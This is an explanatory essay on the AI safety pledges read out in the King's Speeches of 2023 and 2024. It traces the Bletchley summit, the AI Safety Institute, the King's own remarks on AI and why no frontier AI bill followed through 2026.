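# AI safety commitments in the King's Speeches of 2023 and 2024

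## Who writes the King's Speech, and does it show what the King thinks?

The King's Speech is the address that the British monarch reads to both Houses of Parliament at the start of each session to announce what the government plans to do. In *The King's Speech 2023* (2023), read on 7 November, Charles III said that the United Kingdom would "continue to lead international discussions to ensure that Artificial Intelligence is developed safely". In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), read on 17 July, he said that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government was responsible for the first commitment and Keir Starmer's Labour government for the second.

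The Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, explains in *What is the King's Speech?* that the government writes the speech and the monarch "simply reads it out". Because the King reads the whole text in the first person, with phrases such as "My Government will" and "My Ministers will", someone new to the custom could easily take both AI promises for his own. The Society explains that the government is the King's only in the formal sense that he appoints it.

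### The session and the ceremony

A session, or working period of Parliament, usually lasts about a year, but the first one after a general election tends to run longer, according to *King's Speech*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works. The session that opened in July 2024 lasted almost two years. There was no King's Speech in 2025, and the next was set for 13 May 2026, so the July 2024 speech remained the latest one to set out the government's programme throughout that session.

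On the day, the King travels from Buckingham Palace to the House of Lords, puts on the crown and robe of state and takes the throne. An official known as Black Rod goes to fetch the MPs, who shut the door of the Commons in Black Rod's face and open it only after three knocks. The MPs then stand at the far end of the Lords chamber and, by custom, listen in silence. One government MP stays at Buckingham Palace as a pretend hostage to guarantee the King's safe return.

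Much of this ceremony marks limits on the monarch's power. The shut door recalls the Civil War and the independence of the Commons. Before debating the speech, each House gives a token first reading to a bill of its own to show that it can take up business the King did not mention. In the Commons this is the Outlawries Bill, whose title goes back to 1727. AP's *Trumpets, tiaras and tradition on display* (2024) describes the day as a display of Britain's passage from absolute monarchy to a democracy in which the elected Commons holds the real power.

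The ceremony can take place without the monarch. The lord chancellor read the speech in 1959 and 1963, when Elizabeth II was pregnant, and Charles read it as Prince of Wales in May 2022 because his mother could not attend. The use of stand-ins suggests that the speech does not express the sovereign's own opinions.

### How ministers make the text

Government departments compete to get their bills into the speech. The Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), a manual for the civil servants who prepare bills, sets out the process. A department that wants a bill in the next session must bid for a slot by letter to the Leader of the House of Commons, who chairs a Cabinet committee on parliamentary business and legislation. The committee usually receives about twice as many bids as there are slots. It judges each bid by the bill's priority and readiness, then advises the Cabinet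 on what the programme should contain. As the speech approaches, the committee reviews the list and can postpone or remove a bill whose department has fallen behind.

The departments are competing for time in the Commons chamber, where government bills tend to get no more than a third of the hours, and often less.

Under the manual, ministers should also not commit themselves in public to legislating in the coming session until the committee has agreed to include the bill. Before that they may say only that they intend to legislate "when parliamentary time allows", and only if their colleagues have already agreed the policy. The announcement normally comes in the King's Speech. A bill named there has therefore already been chosen over others, at least if everyone has followed the manual. A general statement of policy does not go through that selection. The AI sentence of 2023 was a general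 statement about diplomacy, and the Institute for Government's *What was in the 2023 King's speech?* (2023) noted that the government did not then intend to legislate on AI. The 2024 sentence did concern legislation, though ministers promised only to "seek" it.

The government's *Queen's Speech explainer* (2016) says the content is "entirely drawn up by the government and approved by the Cabinet". *King's Speech*, a page in UK Parliament's guide to procedure, likewise says that the government writes the speech and the King delivers it. According to the Institute for Government, he reads it in a neutral tone by custom, so that nobody can tell from his voice what he thinks of it. The Cabinets of the day were therefore responsible for both AI sentences.

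### What the speech binds anyone to

The speech is not legally binding, and the Institute for Government says it does not bind the government. Ministers need not introduce the bills they have announced, and they may introduce others.

The Commons spends about six days debating a motion to thank the King for his speech, then votes. Opponents can propose amendments, of which the Speaker may pick up to four. The Lords also debate the speech, but by custom they don't vote at the end. An amendment can occasionally change policy. In 2017 the Labour MP Stella Creasy proposed one, with support from several parties, about women from Northern Ireland seeking abortions in England, and the government changed its position before MPs could vote. A government defeat would be far more serious, because it would suggest that the government had lost the confidence of the Commons. This last happened in 1924,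 when Stanley Baldwin lost the vote and resigned as prime minister.

The vote is close to a formality for a government with a comfortable majority. The Hansard Society wrote in *Back to Business*, its guide to the July 2024 opening, that the debate is only really a test for governments with a slim majority or none, and Starmer had just won a landslide. Winning the vote does not make any bill law, since each bill in the programme still has to pass both Houses separately.

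Governments sometimes drop bills they have announced, and they introduce unannounced bills at least as often. The November 2023 speech included a bill to make public venues guard against terrorist attacks, which had already been scrutinised as a draft. Sunak's government never introduced it before the 2024 election, and Starmer's then announced it again, as the Institute for Government's *What was in the 2024 King's Speech?* (2024) records. A few weeks after the speech of May 2022, ministers introduced a Northern Ireland Protocol Bill that had not been in it. That speech listed 31 bills and five draft bills, and Parliament passed 43 government bills over the next 18 months, so at least seven came from outside the list.

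Near the end of both the 2023 and the 2024 speeches, the King said, "Other measures will be laid before you." Ministers include this line so that they can introduce bills the speech didn't mention. According to the Hansard Society, these bills follow the same procedure as those the King announced. So a government could introduce an AI bill in any session without having announced it. It could also let an announced AI bill lapse and face only political consequences.

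### The oil and gas test

Two of Charles's speeches put some strain on the rule that the words are not the King's. He has campaigned on the environment for decades. In *A speech by HRH The Prince of Wales* (2012), he asked an audience of civil engineers how much longer people could go on "living so wilfully beyond our means", and warned that a quarter of the world's birds and mammals were in danger of extinction. He returned to the theme as King in March 2023, in *A Speech by His Majesty The King* (2023), calling the challenge of climate change and biodiversity loss "more urgent than ever before".

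The King read out different energy policies in 2023 and 2024 because the party in power had changed. In November 2023, under the Conservatives, he announced a bill to "support the future licensing of new oil and gas fields". It would have required annual licensing rounds for the North Sea, and the Institute for Government thought the Conservatives might want to use it to distinguish themselves from Labour before the election. In July 2024, after Labour had won, he said his government was "committed to a clean energy transition" and would set up a publicly owned clean power company.

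The example does not show that the King disliked the licensing bill. Ministers presented it as part of the road to net zero emissions by 2050, and he may or may not have accepted that. The November 2023 speech also had a line about leading action on "climate change and biodiversity loss", the same pairing he had used in March. Anyone who took that phrase as a sign of the King's influence would have to explain the oil and gas fields a few paragraphs earlier. The phrase is also common, and a match between the speech and the monarch's known opinions is very weak evidence that he had anything to do with it.

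The same caution applies to AI, where the match looks closer.

### What the King has said about AI elsewhere

On 1 November 2023, six days before he read out Sunak's programme, the King sent a video message to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where nearly 30 countries met AI companies and agreed a declaration on safety. *King warns of urgent need to 'combat significant risks of powerful AI'* (Elston, 2023) quoted the message at length. The King said that many of the greatest thinkers of the age ranked the rise of powerful AI with the discovery of electricity, the splitting of the atom and the harnessing of fire. He hoped AI would improve cancer treatment and speed the path to clean energy. But he also said there was "a clear imperative" to keep the technology "safe and secure", and that countries should face its risks together, as they had with climate change.

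The King's message to the summit and the government's sentence of the following week make nearly the same point, that AI should be made safe through international cooperation. The similarity is limited evidence of the King's own views, because his ministers had organised the summit to promote that policy, and a message at odds with it would have been a constitutional incident. He also attributed the boldest claims in the message to "many of the greatest thinkers", and introduced the forecast that AI could surpass human understanding with "some predict", without naming anyone.

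By September 2026 the King was speaking more freely. He invited about 30 leading figures in AI to Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. A royal official had told Politico beforehand that the King would not offer his own views and wished to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate" (relayed by Stan, 2026, in *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for*). But on 17 September he called the substance and pace of AI development "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure", according to the Associated Press story carried as ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026). He spoke of "existential dangers" if the technology fell into the wrong hands, and asked whether people did not need "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". An earlier version of the story, by Chan (2026), in *The king and AI*, drew on excerpts that reporters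 had received in advance. In one, the King told the executives that people were anxious for reassurance that "we will not lose control of our destiny".

These are opinions in the ordinary sense, even though one was phrased as a question, but they do not propose a policy. In the reported remarks, the King named no company or country and asked for no law. He wanted his guests to think about the principles that should guide AI development and how to build international consensus. One guest, the Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, argued in his own speech afterwards that it was up to each company to hold back a product that was not safe enough.

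The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, led confidential talks after the meeting. It published the resulting ten Dumfries House Principles eleven weeks after the meeting, on 4 December 2026, the day the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace for the people who had contributed. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), they require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans always to stay in control of it, because the "stakes are ultimate". They also require developers to deal with unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". According to the Reuters report published as The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), others are warmer towards the industry, calling AI an essential engine of human progress and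 saying its benefits and burdens should fall fairly. The principles also describe prudence with the most advanced models as common sense.

Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all helped draw up the Dumfries House Principles. The King prompted the principles and publicly welcomed them, but as a joint text they are a poor guide to his own opinions on any single point. His concern for nature does come through. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), from The King's Foundation, describes the approach as "environmentally conscious" and refers to the wisdom of the natural world, a favourite theme of his. The principles are not binding. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, praised the initiative because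 it "looks beyond regulation".

The King has elsewhere said something close to the 2023 sentence, but nothing close to the 2024 one, which proposed legal requirements on AI developers. His nearest remark was the phrase "sufficient means of control", which he used two years after reading out Starmer's pledge.

### What ministers knew, and what the King may have told them

The organisers invited ministers to Dumfries House, where the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was among the guests. Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, came to the December reception. None of the reports of either event, nor the Ditchley Foundation's statement, mentions whether a minister had read or approved the King's remarks in advance. The excerpts in Chan's story show that the King had a prepared text in September, which a minister could have read beforehand. It would be a guess to treat the remarks as government policy,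 or as a departure from it.

The monarch can also express his views privately. The Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot held in *The English Constitution* (1867), still the usual reference on the point, that the sovereign had a right to encourage and to warn ministers. Charles can do both at his regular, confidential audiences with the prime minister. ABC News loosely describes the modern version as a power to "nudge policymakers and business leaders behind the scenes".

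The King may have raised AI with Sunak, Starmer or Burnham, and given how he talks about it in public, it would be a little surprising if he never had. But his right to warn is not evidence that he did, or that a warning changed a line in a speech. The timing of public remarks doesn't show influence either. On 30 November 2026, four days before the reception, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans had to remain in control of AI. The King may have influenced Burnham, or Burnham may have influenced what the King said at the reception. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same in public since September, so it is also possible that neither influenced the other.

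## What did the November 2023 speech say about AI, and what came of it?

In *The King's Speech 2023*, Sunak's government gave AI safety one sentence, promising that the UK would "continue to lead international discussions" aimed at the safe development of AI. The promise appeared among the foreign policy items, between a line on climate change and a list of conferences that the UK was about to host. Ministers did not commit to ensuring that AI was developed safely, or say what the talks should produce or by when, so almost any summit that Britain helped to run would have kept the promise.

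The briefing notes that Downing Street published with *The King's Speech 2023* reprint the speech with the name of a bill in brackets after each passage that required legislation, but there is no bill named after the sentence on AI. The notes list 21 bills, none of them on AI safety. Sunak's introduction to the notes has a paragraph on AI, and the only concrete item in it is a new AI Safety Institute.

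### What there was to continue

Most of the government's leadership on AI safety came in the fortnight before the speech. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". The government had already put £100 million into an AI taskforce, which became the institute. The institute was to test new models for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme.

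The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, to which the King had sent his video message, followed on 1 and 2 November. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, described the results to MPs on the day after the King's Speech. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said the organisers would probably have settled, back in the summer, for getting AI safety onto the international agenda. They came away with rather more:

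- In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on what frontier AI was and what risks it carried. The United States and China both signed. Clifford conceded that the organisers had to keep the text "relatively high-level".
- The countries commissioned a report on the state of the science, loosely modelled on the UN's climate panel. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, agreed to chair it.
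- Nine AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release.
- South Korea and France agreed to host further summits.

China was not part of the testing agreement, which covered the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia. Clifford said the organisers had always planned to discuss it only with like-minded countries, and that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China anyway.

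The testing agreement was the most ambitious of these results but also the easiest to leave. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called it "truly a game changer" in the Commons on 9 November. In the exchange that followed, printed in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), Labour's Matt Rodda asked how the government would compel a new company to join and what would happen if a company stopped cooperating. Donelan did not answer either question, but replied that the agreement was the start of a process and that the UK already had regulators.

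AISI has since kept at least some of its access. In a Lords debate in June 2026, the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko said that AISI was the only government body outside America to which Anthropic had given its Claude Mythos Preview model for safety testing (Hansard, 2026). But he pointed out that AISI was still only a unit inside a government department, and that ministers could repurpose or close it overnight. He had proposed a private member's bill to make it an independent body in law, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot.

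### Self-driving cars and machine learning

Another passage of the speech was about AI, though it did not use the term. Ministers promised legal frameworks for emerging industries "such as self-driving vehicles", and said they would encourage innovation in "machine learning", the technique behind nearly all modern AI. Bills did accompany these promises.

The Automated Vehicles Bill regulated AI strictly. A vehicle would count as self-driving only if it could drive safely and obey traffic law without a human monitoring it, and the Department for Transport would have to authorise it before it went on the road. While the vehicle drove itself, a company would be responsible for how it drove, and the person behind the wheel would be immune from prosecution for the driving. A company that broke the safety rules could be fined or suspended, and serious breaches could be crimes. The bill also set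 up investigations of incidents so that the rules could be improved.

The notes linked the King's line about machine learning to the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, but their account of the bill does not mention the subject again after quoting him. It covers scientific research, digital identity checks, nuisance calls, cookie pop-ups and paperwork for small businesses.

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act on 20 May 2024. The Act left much of its substance to secondary legislation. *Automated Vehicles Act*, a briefing by the law firm Kennedys, counts 35 powers in the bill for ministers to fill in detail this way. The data bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election.

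The government was willing to regulate self-driving vehicles before they reached the public, but not general-purpose AI models. It had some reason to treat them differently. People have a fair idea of what makes a car unsafe, and the Law Commissions had spent four years reviewing the law on self-driving vehicles. Nobody had done comparable work on general-purpose models.

### Why there was no AI bill

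Sunak had given his reasons at the Royal Society, where he said the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He called this a point of principle, since his government would always have a presumption in favour of innovation. He also made a better argument, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand", and proposed to build the expertise inside government first. In the same speech, he warned of AI-assisted biological weapons and, in the most unlikely but extreme case, of humanity losing control of AI completely.

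Donelan also told the Commons that a law took about a year to pass, while the next generation of models would arrive within six months. That was a good reason to arrange testing at once, but it didn't justify not starting on a bill, since the government could have done both.

Labour wanted the missing bill to set binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, and Rodda complained that ministers had planned a bill on pedicabs but none on frontier AI. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in its interim report of 31 August 2023, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, had asked for a much smaller, tightly focused bill in the coming session. The bill would give existing regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness. The government's white paper of March 2023 had set out these principles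 for regulators to apply to AI in their own fields, and ministers expected to introduce the legal duty eventually.

The committee's chair, Greg Clark, a Conservative and former cabinet minister, called the omission "disappointing" in the committee's statement *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023). He said the new session was the last chance to pass significant legislation before the general election, and probably before 2025. By then, the European Union and the United States might have set the rules that everyone else followed.

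Clark put the point to Donelan in person on 13 December, in a session recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). She confirmed that the government planned no AI bill in that parliamentary session, but said every country would "eventually have to legislate". Clark asked how a one-clause bill telling regulators to heed the government's own principles would stifle innovation. Donelan said it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that one aspect, and that a law on AI ought to tackle other issues too. She never said what harm the clause would do. When she objected that the white paper had not promised a law within that Parliament, Clark quoted its wording, "when parliamentary time allows", which is a stock phrase from the Cabinet Office manual.

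Clark made the stronger argument. Sunak's point that too little was known is a serious objection to a law on frontier models, which in 2023 would have had to define dangers that nobody could yet measure well, but a very weak one to a duty to consider five principles that ministers had written themselves. Clark's bill would have done almost nothing about the dangers Sunak had described, though.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was worried about people already affected by AI. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said in Research Live's *UK risking being ‘left behind’ on AI regulation without new laws* (2023) that there could be "no substitute for legislation" if people were to have proper protection and routes to redress. He thought existing data protection and equality laws left gaps, and that the government was weakening those laws in some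 areas.

The fear of being left behind was about half right. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. But the American measure that Clark and Rodda had in mind was an executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025 on his first day back in office.

### From February 2024 to the election

In February 2024 the government published its reply to the white paper consultation and moved a little towards its critics. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, summarised the new position for the Lords in March, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024). He said that every country would need to legislate once it better understood the risks of the most capable systems, and that developers of those systems might need "additional binding measures". The government was consulting experts on what the measures could be and planned to report later in the year.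 It also gave regulators £10 million to build their AI skills and asked the main ones to publish their AI plans by 30 April.

By this point the two main parties disagreed more about when to impose binding rules on frontier AI developers than about whether to do it. This was a considerable change from October, when Sunak had called not rushing to regulate a point of principle, though neither he nor Donelan had ever ruled out a law.

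Some peers thought the international effort was flagging too. On 10 May the Ulster Unionist Lord Empey told Camrose that Sunak had taken a lead but that the country was now slipping back. Camrose did not accept that there had been a "loss of momentum" and pointed out that the UK was about to co-host the next summit with South Korea.

That summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Each promised to publish a framework for assessing severe risks and to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. As written, the commitments went well beyond the Bletchley testing agreement, and they brought in a Chinese company. But they were voluntary,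 each company set its own thresholds, and no government could penalise a company that ignored its commitments.

On the summit's second day, Sunak called the general election for 4 July, so his government never published its promised findings on binding measures. The science committee issued its last report during the campaign, announcing it under the title *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. The committee addressed its recommendations to the next government and said that working through existing regulators was the right approach.

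### Lord Holmes's bill

One AI bill did make progress in that session, without the government's help. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill on 22 November 2023, two weeks after the speech. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* gives its full text, in nine clauses.

Holmes proposed an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them, and monitor risks across the economy. Any business that developed, deployed or used AI would need a designated AI officer. Anyone training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had consent. Customers would get clear labels and health warnings, and accredited outsiders could audit companies' systems. Ministers would set most of the detail in regulations, which could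 create offences and fines.

The bill was far broader than the one Clark's committee wanted, and it contained nothing aimed at the most powerful models. Read literally, it would have required a corner shop that used a chatbot to appoint an AI officer. Camrose told the Lords that it was too soon to require such officers even for the most capable systems, and that the duty could quickly become burdensome.

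The Lords nevertheless gave the bill its third reading on 10 May 2024. Labour's Lord Leong wished it well and said that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation". Parliament dissolved twenty days later, before MPs had debated the bill, and it lapsed. Holmes introduced it again on 4 March 2025, under Labour, but Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* lists no stage after its formal first reading. In a debate in June 2026, he was still asking ministers for a similar bill. Sunak had not changed his mind much either. The Labour peer Baroness Alexander said in the same debate that Sunak had advised caution about moving first only the week before.

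### The refusal in Paris

France held the next summit in February 2025, by which time Labour ministers had inherited the UK's claim to leadership. Bengio's team had published the full science report in January, with a secretariat inside the British government. About 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed the summit's closing declaration, but the UK and the United States refused. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security.

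The UK's refusal to sign the Paris text in 2025 looked bad for a country that had started the series of summits fifteen months earlier and persuaded both China and the United States to sign the same declaration. The refusal was not necessarily a retreat from safety, because the text was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable and contained little about the extreme risks that were the focus at Bletchley. A government very concerned about those risks might well have found the text weak.

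Three days after the summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias, which Sunak had put in its remit in 2023. Holmes (2026), in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, called the name change "not helpful" at a time when public trust was already declining.

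## What did the July 2024 speech promise, and why did no AI bill follow?

The press had expected an AI bill in Labour's first King's Speech. Instead, on 17 July 2024, thirteen days after the election, the King said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" the people developing the most powerful AI models. Starmer stayed in office for two more years, but his government never introduced that legislation.

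### The wording

The weakest part of the sentence on AI was "seek to". *The King's Speech 2024* uses the phrase "a Bill will be introduced" nine times, on subjects as varied as bus services, vapes and a football regulator. Ministers mostly used "seek" for things they could not guarantee, such as shorter NHS waiting times or a security pact with the European Union. AI was the only subject on which they said they would seek legislation. This wording was odd for a government that had just won a landslide and could introduce any bill it liked.

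"The appropriate legislation" could have meant a separate bill, a few clauses in another bill, or regulations under an existing Act. "Place requirements" was a firmer commitment, because legal requirements are binding, but ministers did not say what companies would have to do or who would check compliance. "Those working to develop" the models meant the companies that build them, not the banks and hospitals that use them, and could include a company still training a model that nobody outside had seen. Ministers did not define "most powerful".

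The AI sentence came in the paragraph on employment rights, straight after a promise to ban exploitative practices at work, though it had nothing to do with work. The published text has "[Employment Rights Bill]" just before the AI sentence and no bill's name after it. The promises to charge VAT on private school fees and to restrict junk food advertising had no bill names after them either, and the government carried out both by other legal routes, but in those cases ministers had said what the law would do. For policies that were not ready, ministers could also promise a draft bill, as they did on four subjects, including a ban on conversion practices, but they did not promise one on AI.

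In *The King's Speech*, DAC Beachcroft lawyers Allnutt, Given and colleagues (2024) counted only two references to "artificial intelligence" in 104 pages of briefing notes. One is the King's sentence, and the other is in Starmer's introduction, where he promised to "harness the power of artificial intelligence as we look to strengthen safety frameworks". The notes to *The King's Speech 2024* also use the abbreviation "AI" at least once, but under a bill on the safety of goods on sale, such as e-bikes. Each listed bill got a section headed "What does the Bill do?", but frontier AI got no section.

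### The manifesto and Kyle's plan

Before the election, Labour's manifesto chapter *Kickstart economic growth* had been more direct than the speech, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The same sentence promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. The King did not mention deepfakes, but that promise got further than the one on AI regulation. In the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Parliament made it an offence to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent.

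Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had described the possible binding rules in February 2024. "We will move from a voluntary code to a statutory code," he told the BBC, according to Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*. The voluntary code was the testing agreement from Bletchley Park. Under Kyle's plan, companies would have to tell the government when they intended to develop a system above a certain capability level. They would also have to test it for safety under independent oversight and hand over all the test data. Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* adds a duty to protect information with tough security.

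Later that month he asked Donelan in the Commons why she was "waiting for a Labour Government to keep this country safe", an exchange printed in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024).

By the summer Kyle was stressing continuity. At London Tech Week on 12 June, he said that Labour did not want to disrupt the voluntary code, but wanted to make sure that companies kept to it and that new entrants knew there was a law behind it (Davies, 2024, *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*). He also promised to put AISI "on a statutory footing", which would have given it a basis in law.

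*Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by Deniston, Edwards and Bond, suggested that Kyle's February list could form part of the "requirements", but neither the speech nor the notes confirmed this. It also noted that the EU AI Act was far broader than Labour's plan. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk, bans a few, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and puts heavy duties on others, such as software that screens job applicants. Labour's plan would have left all these uses to existing regulators.

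The closest match is a separate chapter of the EU Act on general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The EU presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and a company can work out its total in advance. Kyle's threshold was capability, which is closer to what makes a model dangerous but harder to know before the model exists. Companies would have had to forecast capability, since they were to report their plans before training. Ministers never published a definition, so it isn't clear how they meant companies to do this.

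### From "next year" to no date

Kyle made his clearest promise in office on 6 November 2024, at a Financial Times conference. He said that the voluntary agreement was working, that the government would legislate in the next year to make it binding, and that AISI would become an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers. Reports differ on the deadline. Tech Monitor wrote that he would present the bill in the current parliamentary session, which ended in spring 2026, and the law firm Linklaters understood him the same way. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle* quotes the Financial Times as saying "the current parliament", which can run until 2029. On either reading, "next year" meant 2025, and no bill appeared that year.

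A month later, Kyle told a parliamentary committee that companies would not face stricter conditions on safety testing once the code became law (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*). He wanted to avoid "over-regulation". The bill he now had in mind would mostly have stopped companies from abandoning commitments they had already made. That would still have been useful, since Donelan had been unable to say what would happen if a company did so.

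The first reported postponement came in February 2025, when the Guardian, citing three Labour sources, wrote that ministers had meant to publish a short bill before Christmas but were now unlikely to do so before the summer. The bill would have required companies to hand over large models for testing by AISI. Starmer's government replied that it was still committed to legislation and was refining its proposals. It said it would hold a public consultation in due course, but never did.

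In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle had dropped the short bill and wanted a "comprehensive" one, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next session. The next King's Speech was not expected until about May 2026, so this delayed the bill by roughly a year.

Starmer replaced Kyle with Liz Kendall in a reshuffle that September. In October she made her first large proposal on AI rules, an "AI Growth Lab" in which companies could test products while the government suspended or adjusted particular regulations. She set no date for a bill on frontier models, but she acted faster on the narrower danger of sexualised deepfakes. In January 2026, after people had used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, she told MPs that she would bring the new deepfake offence into force and ban tools designed to undress people in photographs.

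Pressure for an AI bill had grown in the meantime. In December 2025, more than 100 MPs and peers backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reported that critics thought the political energy of the Bletchley summit had faded and softer, voluntary approaches had largely replaced calls for binding international action.

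### The speech of 13 May 2026

The King did not mention AI in *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), and the list of bills included none on AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) described an AI bill as "conspicuous in its absence". Rodda's 2023 complaint about pedicabs also applied to his own party's programme, which included a draft bill on taxis but none on frontier AI.

The briefing notes, *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), do discuss AI, most fully under the Regulating for Growth Bill. This bill would create powers to set up "sandboxes", which are supervised trials in which the government temporarily relaxes a rule so that a business can test a new product in real conditions. For example, if a rule written before AI existed stopped a hospital from using an AI diagnostic tool, ministers could suspend or modify the rule for the trial, with safeguards for patients and staff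 and a regulator watching. If the trial went well, they could quickly make the change permanent.

The possible uses listed in the notes include AI-enabled medical devices, crewless ships and "cross-cutting AI sandboxes" for products used in several industries. Ministers insisted that the bill was "not about deregulation". They pointed to the Financial Conduct Authority's existing scheme, which had helped firms launch faster and raise more money. The bill would also give leading regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive, a stronger legal duty to consider growth, though not at the expense of their core work.

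Sandboxes make sense where an old rule blocks a useful product, but they do very little to fulfil the 2024 promise, because developers of frontier models had few British rules to be exempted from. Policy Connect, a think tank that works with parliamentarians, called sandboxes useful but "not a substitute" for legislation on AI.

Ministers knew that the models were becoming more dangerous. The notes on the cyber security bill record AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially better at cyber offence than any model previously assessed.

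Starmer was by then facing what Jones (2026), writing for a privacy professionals' association, called "undoubtedly his sternest political test yet". Burnham replaced him in July, two months into the new session.

### Explaining the delay

Ministers said they needed time to get the proposals right. That is believable for July 2024, when they had been in office for less than two weeks. Osborne Clarke's *What did the UK King's Speech contain for business?* (2024) suggests that the text was unfinished or that ministers had not settled some of the harder questions. But it also notes that the technology department had been working on draft legislation for some time. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* mentions persistent rumours that the Conservatives had been preparing to make the voluntary testing commitments mandatory. Labour probably inherited some earlier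 work, and after two years without a consultation, the need for more time is a poor excuse.

The Tony Blair Institute wanted a bill but thought it would be hard to write. Experts disagreed about which risks were most pressing, and nobody knew what future systems would be able to do or how best to test them. These difficulties are a better argument against detailed safety standards than against Kyle's later plan, which would have made companies' existing promises legally binding.

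Ministers also said that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. This makes sense for a lending algorithm, which a financial regulator can examine, but not for frontier models, because no existing regulator was responsible for testing them before release. The manifesto had singled out frontier developers for that reason.

In February 2025, the Guardian's sources gave a different reason for the delay. They said ministers wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The timing is consistent with this account. Kyle promised his bill the day after the American election, and the delay became public a month after Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI and less than two weeks after Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris declaration. In September 2025, the two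 governments signed a technology agreement, and American companies pledged tens of billions of pounds of investment in Britain. However, the main evidence comes from anonymous sources, and ministers did not give this reason in public. It also can't explain the weak wording of July 2024, because Biden was still president then and his order was in force.

Copyright explains the second postponement better than the first. Musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly to a December 2024 proposal that would have let AI companies train on their work unless the rights holders opted out. Peers then held up the government's data bill over the issue until June 2025, the same month Kyle's plan for a comprehensive bill emerged. Osborne Clarke had named copyright as one of the unsettled questions two days after the 2024 speech, and Taylor Wessing (2024) was still describing mixed messages about the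 bill's contents that November. But ministers chose to tie copyright to AI safety, since AISI could test whether a model helps with biological weapons without the copyright dispute being settled.

Of the explanations for the missing bill, growth policy has the strongest evidence, because much of it comes from ministers. Ball (2026) recalls in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Starmer repeatedly said growth would depend partly on AI. According to the 2026 briefing notes, nearly a third of British AI start-up leaders were considering moving abroad because of complex regulation and a shortage of capital. Marina Jirotka and Keri Grieman, who study technology and society, wrote in the New Statesman (2025) that the government's hesitancy seemed to come from "the fear of hobbling a potential cash cow".

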